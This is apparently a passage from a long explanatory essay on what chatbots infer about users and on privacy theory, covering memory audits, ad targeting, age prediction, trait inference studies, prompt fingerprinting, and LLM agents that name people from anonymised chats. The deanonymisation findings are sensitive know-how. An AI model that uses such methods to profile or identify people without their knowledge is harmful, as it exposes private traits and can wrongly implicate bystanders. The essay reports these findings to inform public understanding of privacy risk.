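| Garimella | 12,112 | Labels from GPT-5 | 99.4% |

Estimates of how often people asked for an entry range from 0.6% to 4.6%. All three analyses suggest that ChatGPT wrote the great majority of entries without being asked, though that doesn't mean users objected to them. Garimella classed about 65% as nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But the entries also included a database username and password, which OpenAI had said memory would not save, and 5.8% identified people other than the user, such as children, partners and colleagues.

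The health results need more caution. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, but 62% of those were details such as age, gender or occupation that supposedly gave context to a medical question. Their risk scores suggest a figure of 18%, because the model that labelled the entries gave the other 82% the lowest score, which was meant for text with no personal health information. They also told the model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so questions about a sick relative could count as health disclosures.

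Their most striking claim is that ChatGPT turned temporary symptoms into permanent traits. They give examples, with details changed to protect privacy, such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They don't count how often this happened or check whether the symptoms had passed. Active symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, so ChatGPT seems to have left most symptoms out of memory. High-risk material was equally common in both, at 3.6%.

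A saved note in the present tense has no end date, and OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories go stale. If Dana's cough cleared up in March, ChatGPT could still treat her as ill in October. Dreaming might fix that by changing the note to say that she used to have a cough. The new note would be more accurate, but over several years such corrections could add up to a medical history.

Both audits cover saved memories, not the profiles that dreaming produces. The audits may be hard to repeat for the new system because Zaman and Hoque found that by September 2026 ChatGPT's data export no longer seemed to include memory entries. Researchers can still ask volunteers for their summaries, but those are incomplete.

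### Guessing who is a minor

Companies also use people's activity for purposes other than improving answers. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting whether ChatGPT users were under 18. It said the predictions drew on the age a user had given, how long the account had existed, the times of day the user was usually active, and patterns of use over time. Accounts that the system judged to belong to minors got extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play.

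Estimating whether a user is a minor is attribute inference, and it doesn't require the user to mention school or a birthday. It can mistake an adult for a child or a child for an adult. OpenAI chose to apply its restrictions for minors when it was unsure, which protects more minors but also restricts more adults.

The number of adults affected depends heavily on how many users are minors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. (These rates are invented.)

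At launch, an adult whom the system had mistaken for a minor could restore full access by sending a selfie to an outside identity-checking company. Correcting the mistake this way means sharing more personal information, and a user who would rather not can keep the restricted version. Turning off memory is a separate choice and doesn't settle the question of age.

### Choosing advertisements from conversations

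A remembered profile could also be useful to advertisers. As Garimella points out, memories can record what people are worried about, struggling with or trying to buy.

Meta began using conversations with Meta AI to choose adverts and other content in December 2025. It gave the example of a chat about hiking, which could lead to posts about trails or adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or several other sensitive subjects to choose adverts. Users could adjust their advertising preferences, but they could not exclude their chats from the system while still using the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

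OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matched adverts to the topic of the current conversation and, if personalisation was on, to past chats and earlier responses to adverts. The company said advertisers would see totals such as views and clicks, but not conversations or memories. It also excluded sensitive topics and anyone it believed to be under 18, so a wrong guess about age could also affect who saw adverts.

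ChatGPT users had more ways to refuse. They could turn off personalisation, delete the data used for adverts, or pay for an advert-free plan. Free users could also avoid adverts by accepting fewer messages. Users who turned off personalisation could still see adverts based on the current conversation.

OpenAI makes a more specific promise about health records that users sync to ChatGPT from outside accounts. It says it does not "target ads on data synced via Connected Health Accounts". If Dana types her symptoms into an ordinary chat instead, she has to rely on the general exclusion for sensitive topics.

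Excluding a topic doesn't always prevent someone from inferring it from other topics. A system might ignore Dana's religion and still show her adverts for Ramadan groceries because she asked for recipes. The inference could also be wrong, since she might have been cooking for her in-laws. An irrelevant grocery advert does little harm, but if it appears on a shared screen, the person sitting next to Dana could draw a conclusion about her, whether or not it is true.

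## How much can a text history reveal about the person who wrote it?

A long text history can reveal a good deal about its writer, mainly because weak clues add up. But some traits are much easier to infer than others, and models make many mistakes.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose a reader wants to know whether Dana has a long-term illness, and that 1 person in 21 has one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Before the reader opens a single chat, the odds that she is ill are 1 to 20. Each clue then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times more common the clue is among people with the trait than among people without it:

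odds after = odds before × *L₁* × *L₂* × *L₃* × *L₄*, where *L* = P(clue, given the trait) / P(clue, given no trait)

Dana's sick note and pharmacy costs are two such clues. She might open two more chats, one about working from home at short notice and one about her health insurance.

| Clue | Multiplies the odds by | Probability from this clue alone | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 5% |
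| Another sick day | 3 | 13% | 13% |
| Pharmacy costs | 4 | 17% | 38% |
| Working from home at short notice | 2 | 9% | 55% |
| Health insurance | 5 | 20% | 86% |

Together the four clues multiply the odds by 120, from 1 to 20 up to 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. No single clue raises it above 20%. Language models learn from their training text which details tend to go together, though they don't carry out this calculation step by step.

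Simple multiplication works only if the clues are independent, meaning that among people who are ill, one clue makes the others no more likely, and the same holds among people who are not. Real clues often overlap, and a reader who treats overlapping clues as independent will be too confident. For example, a bad flu could explain both the sick day and the pharmacy costs, so once the reader knows about the sick day, the pharmacy costs might multiply the odds by only 1.5. The final figure then drops to 69%. If the insurance question also multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 5, the figure drops to 47%.

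Clues can also reveal more together than separately. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the booking code was meaningless without the directory entry that explained it.

A guess that is right 86% of the time is still wrong for about one in seven people with the same clues. Dana, for example, may be buying the medicine for her mother.

### Age, gender and country

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from people's Reddit posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes the main change as lower cost. A model relies on the same clues as a skilled investigator, but it is cheap enough to use on large numbers of people.

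Chatbot users write differently from forum users because they mostly want something done. Zaman and Garimella (2026) therefore tested real ChatGPT histories in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. Their 1,057 donors lived in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and were apparently the same people whose stored memories Zaman and Hoque audited. The researchers could check the guesses against the donors' survey answers.

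The researchers first used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to discard every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as one beginning "As a single mother". They then used the same model to predict each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

This filter left some strong clues. Messages stayed in their original language, so Portuguese pointed to Brazil. The paper is inconsistent about whether the filter removed place names.

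Zaman and Garimella report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of people the model labelled as women who were women, and recall is the share of women whom the model labelled correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model's precision for women was 0.76 and its recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The weighted F1 averages the scores of all groups, with larger groups counting for more.

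| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1, always guessing the largest group | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Weighted F1, conventional classifier | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Weighted F1, Llama | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share correct, always guessing the largest group | 43% | 66% | 40% |
| Share correct, Llama | 81% | 76% | 52% |

The gender result looks more modest when compared with the last two rows. Two-thirds of the donors were men, so always guessing "male" would have been right 66% of the time, and Llama's accuracy was only ten points higher. On age, Llama barely beat a conventional classifier based on features such as word counts and sentence length. The country result is the strongest, but language and possibly place names made that task easier.

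To test how much text the model needs, the researchers gave Llama the first 5% of each history, then the first 10%, and so on. They report that gender and country typically became clear within the first 5%, but that figure excludes users for whom the model never settled on the right answer. Across all users, Llama got gender right 73% of the time from the first 5% of messages, and the rest of the history added only three points. With the full history, accuracy rose from 59% to 81% for country and from 43% to 52% for age. For someone who has sent 1,000 messages, the first 5% is 50 messages, so even a fairly new user reveals most of what the model can infer about gender.

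A model that writes personas would normally see the self-descriptions as well. Before filtering, Llama marked 34.5% of the donors' 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about work or education. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers told Llama to assume that users were asking about themselves. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), where invented users often stated such traits outright, a model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

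To compare chats with older kinds of data, Zaman and Garimella repeated the test on the Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing of 212 of the Indian donors.

| Weighted F1 | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
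| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

YouTube searches did best on religion, partly because people look up prayers and rituals. With only 212 people, chance could explain many of the smaller gaps. The gender scores also overstate how well gender can be predicted, since 174 of the 212 were men. Still, a chat history seems to reveal about as much as a search history, which advertisers have used to profile people for two decades.

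### Personality

Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three groups on personality traits such as extraversion. It beat random guessing in several cases. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy on extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms, so if the baseline were 33%, the model would be right 48% of the time.

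Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the same study reached a top accuracy of 61% and got better results with longer histories. The 61% is hard to interpret without its baseline. If the three groups were the same size, guessing would be right a third of the time, and 61% would be impressive. If 55% of people fell into the middle group, always guessing "middle" would do nearly as well.

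How much a text history reveals depends heavily on the kind of conversation. Peters (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had people talk to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and compared its estimates of their personality traits with their actual traits. When the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant, the average correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When it tried to draw out personal information, the correlation was 0.44. Squaring these figures shows that the estimates account for about 1% of the differences between people in the first case and 20% in the second. People found the probing chatbot as natural and pleasant as one that focused more on ordinary conversation. An assistant that asks friendly follow-up questions might therefore learn much more about Dana than one that only drafts her emails.

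Even very personal material gives an incomplete picture of someone's personality. *FACET* (2026) describes estimates based on life-story interviews that accounted for about a third of the differences in openness, the trait they captured best, but did poorly on agreeableness and neuroticism. It warns against using them for decisions about individuals. Desmarais, by contrast, lists agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) among the traits that Cögendez and colleagues' model predicted best. Because studies disagree about which traits text reveals, a persona's description of Dana as anxious deserves more doubt than its record of her country.

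### A test on people's own accounts

Llama-3.3 and RoBERTa are old by current standards, and newer models may well infer more. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI offered to paying ChatGPT users in January 2026. Fifteen Japanese users asked it to profile them from their past conversations under 18 headings and, for each heading, to separate what they had told it from what it had inferred, or to answer "Not applicable".

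The users rated 72% of the inferences 5 or 6 out of 6 for accuracy. The share was 90% for inferences about the languages they used but only 45% for inferences about who was in their families. For the "facts", which the model was supposed to take from the users' own statements, the overall share was only slightly higher, at 76%.

GPT-5.2 declined to infer a place of origin for 7 of the 15 users and a gender for 6. It never declined to infer personality or values, although these are among the hardest things to check. People also tend to accept broad descriptions of themselves as accurate, so their ratings may be too generous. With only 15 people, one person's answer can move a percentage by about seven points. Because the model worked with people's own accounts, the test is closer to real use than the others, but it can't show how much the model inferred without being told.

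### When the guess is wrong

Zaman and Garimella's model was much less accurate for some groups than for others. It correctly classified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It labelled 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, and only 56 of the 697 men (8%) as women. It didn't place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. It placed 95% of the Indian users in the right country, compared with 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis.

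The researchers read 600 of the explanations that Llama gave for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. Llama tended to guess that people who asked technical questions were men and that people with technical skills were Westerners. It treated good English as a sign of being American, and an interest in current things as a sign of youth. The explanations are useful evidence, but a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer.

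Some of these errors would occur without any stereotype. People over 45 made up about 6% of the donors. A model that starts from the reasonable assumption that most ChatGPT users are young needs strong evidence to classify someone as older, so it can classify most people correctly and still misclassify nearly everyone in a small group.

Zaman and Garimella's counts don't support their claim that the model mistook about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians for Americans or Britons. The model missed about 140 users from the two countries, but it named the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times in total. Its precision for India suggests that it also mistook about 60 people from other countries for Indians.

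Newer models also make unsupported claims about people. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for things like a dating profile or a birthday present idea. A separate model checked every claim about the person against the three facts. The share of claims with no support in those facts ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for the worst model, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%.

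An unsupported claim can still be true, and some of the tasks more or less required models to invent details. In the most concrete tasks, such as choosing a present, 27% of claims were unsupported, compared with 59% when a model had to describe the person's home. A developer who asks a model to fill in a fixed list of traits also pushes it to invent details.

Wrong guesses may also pile up. In a small trial with two invented people, Sun and colleagues found that most models kept adding guesses to the profiles with each round of conversation, and those that added the most rarely removed any. The researchers had instructed the models to preserve earlier entries, though, so a different prompt might reduce the buildup.

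A correct persona can expose something that Dana had kept to herself. But if the assistant wrongly takes her for an American man, it may explain the wrong country's rules on sick leave, and she may never find out why. If she does notice the mistake, she may have to reveal the truth to correct it, as an adult may when ChatGPT takes them for a minor. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they will also expose more people.

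### Recognising a person by their prompts

People sometimes try to keep their chats separate, for example by using a second account or a service that forwards their messages without their name. Their writing may still show that the same person wrote them.

In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested whether a system could identify people from their messages to a chatbot. They used 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 WildChat users. Half of the messages were under about 100 characters. After training on most of the messages, the system correctly identified who had written the rest 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

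A method that only counted words and word pairs reached 63.0%. Those words reflect topics as well as style, so the system may partly have recognised what people kept asking about. The researchers also told users apart by WildChat's scrambled IP addresses, so each "user" was not necessarily one person.

The 64.2% figure applies only when the writer is one of the users already in the system, but an anonymous message could come from a stranger. When Patel and colleagues tested whether their system could distinguish existing users from strangers, it scored only 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

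Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They removed duplicate messages, included strangers and tried to match each dataset's most recent conversations to users known from earlier ones. They set the system so that it wrongly matched at least one conversation for 10% of the strangers. At that setting, it correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of known WildChat users, compared with 1% or less for random guessing.

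The system was therefore about as likely to match a stranger wrongly as to match a known user correctly. If half of the people sending anonymous messages were strangers, at most about half of its matches would be correct. Such matches could help narrow down a search, but each would be poor evidence about the person matched.

People who used AI coding tools were much easier to recognise. The same method correctly matched 50% to 75% of them, although the test included only about 30. They each had about four times as many conversations as the WildChat users, and one correct match was enough to count. Programmers also tend to return to the same project, which may make their conversations easier to link.

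### Putting a name to a history

Someone who has linked Dana's chats to each other still has to connect them to public information to learn her name, and language models with web search have become good at this.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a case in which a model with web access identified one person by reading 30 real ChatGPT conversations together, even though identifying details had already been removed. A rough location and an affiliation left many candidates, a job and a research topic left fewer, and publications and the timing of events left only one. This was a single success, and the researchers didn't know which conversations came from the same user.

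Lermen and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles. An AI agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly gave no answer in the rest. The researchers say these users were probably easier to find than most people, since they had never tried to hide their identities.

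Another of their experiments shows that users are easier to match when there is more text. They split Reddit users' posts about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match the halves. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, could identify people from interviews about using AI at work. The study generated 822 interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. The five best setups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Of the names that the six strongest marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. Three models could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching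 the web, using only what they had learned in training.

Progress has been quick. On 143 of the interviews, each solved by at least one model, GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025 named 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress because GPT-4.1 mini was a small model even when it was new.

Rates like these don't apply to ordinary chatbot users, because Wen and Li chose people with a public presence online. They found only 43 likely matches (3.4%) in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details, and they had no list of names to check those matches against. Someone like Dana, who has published nothing under her own name, would probably be harder to find than a scientist describing a research project.

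A person could still be named by mistake as someone else's match. In Wen and Li's test, when the right person appeared in a model's search results but the model didn't choose them, it named another specific person 82% of the time. In real use, that person might have nothing to do with the conversation and no idea that anyone had connected them to it.

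## How does contextual integrity judge a flow of information, and does an inference count as one?

A model can often infer things about Dana that she never told it. To decide whether this wrongs her, many language model researchers use contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain why people object to surveillance even when nobody learns a secret. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) discusses public surveillance, including street cameras and shoppers' loyalty cards. Anyone may look at a person in the street or at the contents of their trolley, so a theory that protects only private places or private facts gives no reason to object when a company records both. Nissenbaum applied to information an idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that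 spheres of life such as politics, medicine and trade each have their own rules about who should get what.

Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that people care most about whether information flows appropriately. She denies that the right to privacy is a right to control information about oneself or to keep it from others. On her account, telling a doctor about a rash doesn't reduce a patient's privacy, because patients are supposed to tell doctors such things. If privacy meant secrecy, every useful exchange of information would reduce it.

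### Five parameters and a two-stage test

A context is a recognisable area of social life, such as healthcare, education or work, with its own roles, activities, purposes and values. It is not a place, so two doctors discussing their pensions in a hospital corridor are outside the healthcare context.

Each context has norms about information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because many norms are unwritten. Nobody needs a law to know that a friend shouldn't repeat the details of a troubled marriage. To apply these norms, an evaluator describes an information flow by five parameters:

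| Parameter | A patient tells a doctor | The doctor tells the patient's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The doctor |
| Recipient | The doctor | The employer |
| Information type | Symptoms | A diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For a fee, without the patient's knowledge |

The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes. Consent is the most familiar one, but information can also pass in confidence, by sale, under a judge's warrant or because the law requires it. Another is reciprocity, as when pedestrians can see the people who see them. A street camera removes that reciprocity because pedestrians can't see who is watching through it. People who defend the camera because the street is public overlook this change.

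In the first stage of the test, the evaluator compares a new practice with the established norms, one parameter at a time. A departure is a prima facie violation, meaning it counts against the practice until someone justifies it. The doctor's report to the employer departs from healthcare norms in its recipient and its transmission principle, even though the diagnosis is true and the doctor obtained it properly.

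In the second stage, the evaluator asks whether the new practice is better than the old one. Nissenbaum considers who gains and who loses, how the practice affects wider values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. An employer who sees diagnoses can avoid hiring people likely to fall ill, but those people lose job prospects. Evaluators may disagree about how to weigh these interests, but the effect on the purposes of healthcare is clearer. Patients who expect their doctor to report to their employer may lie about their symptoms or stay away, and an untreated infection can spread to others. The practice therefore undermines healthcare, even if employers gain a lot from it.

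The same reasoning can justify a flow that the patient opposes. A patient may object when a doctor reports their infectious disease to public health officials, but the report helps contain the disease, which is also a purpose of healthcare. Under contextual integrity, then, the subject's consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flow to be appropriate.

Nissenbaum favours established norms by default because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise between many people's interests. She accepts that some may serve only the powerful, and hopes those norms will be exposed in the second stage.

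### Where is the flow in an inference?

Nissenbaum uses "flow" to mean the passage of information from one party to another, and Nissenbaum (2007) similarly describes contextual integrity as an account of privacy in terms of the "transfer" of personal information. Dana sent the assistant a sick note and a list of pharmacy costs, but nobody sent it the statement "this user has a recurring illness". The subject of that statement is Dana, the recipient is the company and the information type is health. The statement has no obvious sender, and nobody agreed on a transmission principle.

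On one interpretation, no flow occurs until the company passes the statement on, which would let a company infer anything about its users as long as it kept the results to itself.

Nissenbaum avoids that conclusion in her 2019 article. She compares data to a food chain, in which people derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. In one of her examples, officials match a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees. Each list is fairly ordinary, but anyone who appears on both may be committing fraud.

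Companies tend to assume that the rules for the original data also apply to whatever they infer from it. Nissenbaum imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's data, including weights and step counts, under the loose rules for fitness data. The insurer then applies those rules to its predictions about heart disease. But if a customer's vitamins reveal that she is pregnant, many people would instinctively extend the strict norms for information about pregnancy to information about the vitamins.

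Nissenbaum separates whether someone can infer a fact from whether they may have it, and she adopts neither position as a general rule. Suppose the norms allow Facebook to learn a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. Facebook then departs from those norms if it infers the user's orientation from their friends, just as it would if it bought the information from a data broker.

She makes a similar point about fertiliser. A farmer may buy ammonium nitrate and diesel, but that doesn't give the farmer permission to make a bomb from them. The danger of the product can also justify limits on the ingredients. In 2011, for example, the US government proposed that people buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate should have to register.

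On this approach, an evaluator would ask which ways of learning that someone is ill are proper for a company, and whether this company used one of them. This stretches the word "flow" by treating a company that infers something as if somebody had told it. The stretch seems reasonable, since Dana ends up in the same position either way.

The theory's five parameters do not include how information is used. If Dana tells the assistant that she has asthma and the company later uses this to choose her adverts, the company has learned nothing new but is using the information differently. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged her to add use as a sixth parameter. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded". She was also working with Datta and others on a way to account for where information originated, because the type of information alone might no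 longer be a reliable guide.

Some inferences don't fit any familiar type of information. Data brokers use a category called "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people in the countryside who have little money, and no established norm covers it. Nissenbaum would judge this label as she would "heart disease", because companies can use both to single people out for different treatment.

A profile made of numbers is harder to judge, because people have norms about illness and religion but not about the 93rd number in a vector. Nissenbaum describes a related problem with raw signals such as mouse clicks, which mean nothing to most people until someone interprets them. She admits that her theory does not handle such data well, but adds that rival theories have the same problem, because anyone who defends a right to secrecy or control must still explain why particular data matter.

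### What consent can't settle

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that accepting terms of service, as Dana may have done, does little to justify how a company uses someone's data. A company can't give notice of uses it hasn't thought of yet, and a privacy policy that accurately described every current use would be too complicated for most people to follow.

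Even a well-informed refusal may not protect the person who refuses. The American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry, then looked for similar purchases by other customers to find those who were probably pregnant but hadn't said so. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something make it possible to infer the same thing about everyone else.

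Inferences about Dana's illness work in the same way. Her mention of pharmacy costs can raise the model's estimate that she is ill only if the model has learned from other people that ill people mention such costs more often. Suppose 2,000 of an assistant's million users state their diagnoses. If those users are fairly typical, the company can learn the pattern from them and apply it to the other 998,000, and one more user's refusal to state a diagnosis would make almost no difference.

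This partly explains why the inference about Dana has no sender. It draws on both what she typed and what strangers disclosed, and neither she nor they chose to tell the company that she was ill.

Barocas and Nissenbaum want to keep consent, but they want someone to judge data practices on their merits first. They point to medical research, where a review board decides whether a study's risks are worthwhile before anyone asks a patient to consent. Their argument shows that consent alone can't justify an inference, but it doesn't show that the inference is wrong.

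### Can a deduction wrong someone?

Philosophers disagree about whether an inference can violate someone's right to privacy. In 1975, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people can waive this right by accident, for example by leaving a private picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) take her view to imply that someone who discloses a fact also gives up any claim over what others can deduce from it.

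They reject that view. Their main example is Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Radar read the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if somebody seemed distressed. The charity said that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public. Many people were angry, and Samaritans took the app down permanently within nine days.

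Rumbold and Wilson argue that people can waive a right only on purpose. Carelessness may make it impossible for others to respect part of the right, but the rest survives. If your neighbours argue loudly by an open window, you can't help hearing them, but you can avoid listening closely or repeating what they said. Someone who deliberately discloses one fact likewise keeps their right over a second fact if they didn't realise the first would reveal it.

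Rumbold and Wilson imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to encourage donations to medical research. Brian, a researcher, deduces from it that she has a rare genetic disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say Brian violates her right to privacy, even though she published the DNA herself.

Their view also has a less comfortable result. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he set out to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept this, but they add several limits:

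- Nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion that they can't help drawing.
- An infringement can be justified overall, for example when a detective investigates a suspect.
- The duty covers only facts that the observer has reason to think the person wants to keep private, so Brian may publish Annabel's eye colour.
- People have no privacy right against judgements of their character.

The last limit is hard to apply to an assistant's profile, because "anxious" could be a judgement of Dana's character or a guess about her health.

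In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the opposite view. Under his "Inference Principle", anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his cases, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals kidney failure. Tom infers that Smith has kidney failure, and he seems to have done nothing wrong.

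Mainz gives a general reason for this. If someone starts from an acceptable position and takes only acceptable steps, the result should be acceptable too. He takes the idea from Robert Nozick, who argued that a distribution of property is just if it arose from a just starting point through just exchanges.

Mainz also thinks that Rumbold and Wilson ask too much of people. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and that his new neighbour Jones wants to keep his politics private. If Tim can't help making the connection, he would apparently have to avoid finding out what Jones drives, perhaps by covering his ears when Jones talks about his truck. Mainz also cites Lauritz Munch, who points out that if consent is an act of communication, people can sometimes give it without intending to.

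These objections are fairly convincing for neighbours and dinner guests, but less so for a company that runs a model over people's chats. The company can still process the chats without asking the model for a health profile.

A related argument is also weaker when applied to companies. Persson and Savulescu, in *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, argue that acquiring information is something that happens to a person's mind, not an action, so people can have rights only against the means others use to get information and what they do with it. But someone has to write a prompt and run a model to produce a profile, and those are actions. Mainz doesn't rely on their argument, since he thinks Tim may also let a computer make the inference.

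His principle depends heavily on the word "legitimately". He accepts that companies have obtained much of their data illegitimately, and that they may misuse inferences that were acceptable to make. In a footnote, he considers what would follow if Tom had asked about the dialysis to learn about Smith's kidneys, knowing that Smith didn't realise this and would have objected. Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle wouldn't protect him.

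A company is in a similar position if it invites people to ask for help while planning to infer things they don't expect. If its users know about the plan, Mainz has a better case. He may therefore disagree with Rumbold and Wilson less about chatbots than about Sherlock Holmes, because both views depend heavily on what users understood when they typed.

A recent example gives another reason to doubt that acceptable steps lead to an acceptable result. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) describe a cancer survivor whose country's law lets people withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor turns on a chatbot's memory and talks about the fear that the cancer will return. When the chatbot later helps with an insurance form, its draft doesn't mention cancer but does mention regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits the form,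 and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk.

KC and colleagues argue that each step is lawful, but that together the steps defeat the protection the law was meant to give. Mainz could reply that the harm comes from how the chatbot and the insurer used the information, not from anyone's inference. That reply is consistent with his principle, but it shows that the principle is narrow, because a practice can be wrong without violating the right to privacy as he defines it.

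Munch goes further than Rumbold and Wilson in one respect. According to Mainz, Munch sees no difference for privacy between learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning it by statistical inference. Mainz thinks there is a difference if the data behind the inference were legitimately obtained, but leaves a full reply for another occasion.

### Asking whether an inference is reasonable

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) take a different approach in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They make a legal proposal based on the ethical idea that anyone who draws important conclusions about people should be able to justify them. They mention companies that may be able to infer someone's sexual orientation or predict a suicide attempt, and lenders that have used Facebook data to decide who gets a loan.

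They would require an organisation to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

Suppose the company wants to infer Dana's illness so that the assistant can write better emails. The sick note is a doubtful basis, because she wrote it for her manager. The inference is hardly relevant, since the assistant can write a short, formal email without knowing about her health. It may not be reliable either, since the clues to her illness overlap. An inference that she likes short emails would do much better on all three questions.

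This approach also covers mistakes, which theories about information flow handle less well. If the company wrongly infers from Dana's cooking for her in-laws that she is a Muslim, it is odd to say that the company has received information about her religion. Mainz sets such cases aside because he finds it strange that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy. Dana can still reasonably ask the company to explain and correct the guess.

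The proposal doesn't settle who should decide what is "acceptable". A company would probably find its own inferences relevant, and an outside judge would need a standard for assessing them. Contextual integrity could provide one, because it explains which uses of health information fit the purposes of healthcare or work.

### Does the theory work for chatbots?

A general-purpose chatbot has no single context. Dana used hers for work, immigration, cooking and money. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what people type into language models. More than three-quarters of the papers proposed a method meant to cover every kind of use. They also found 11 publicly available privacy tools, all for general chatbot use. They argue that no single method can suit everyone, because an employee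 handling confidential documents needs stronger protection than someone who wants help with a casual email.

This is a problem for anyone who wants one set of rules for all chats, but contextual integrity can still apply. A call to a doctor has a context even though the telephone itself has none. On this view, each conversation with an assistant likewise has the norms of whatever the user is doing, and a shared memory can break them by carrying information from one conversation to another. KC and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for health advice and later finds that the assistant has drawn on that conversation in an email to a coworker.

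This is hard to apply to real chats. Dana's budget includes pharmacy costs, so it belongs to both household finance and health. A conversation can also change subject halfway through.

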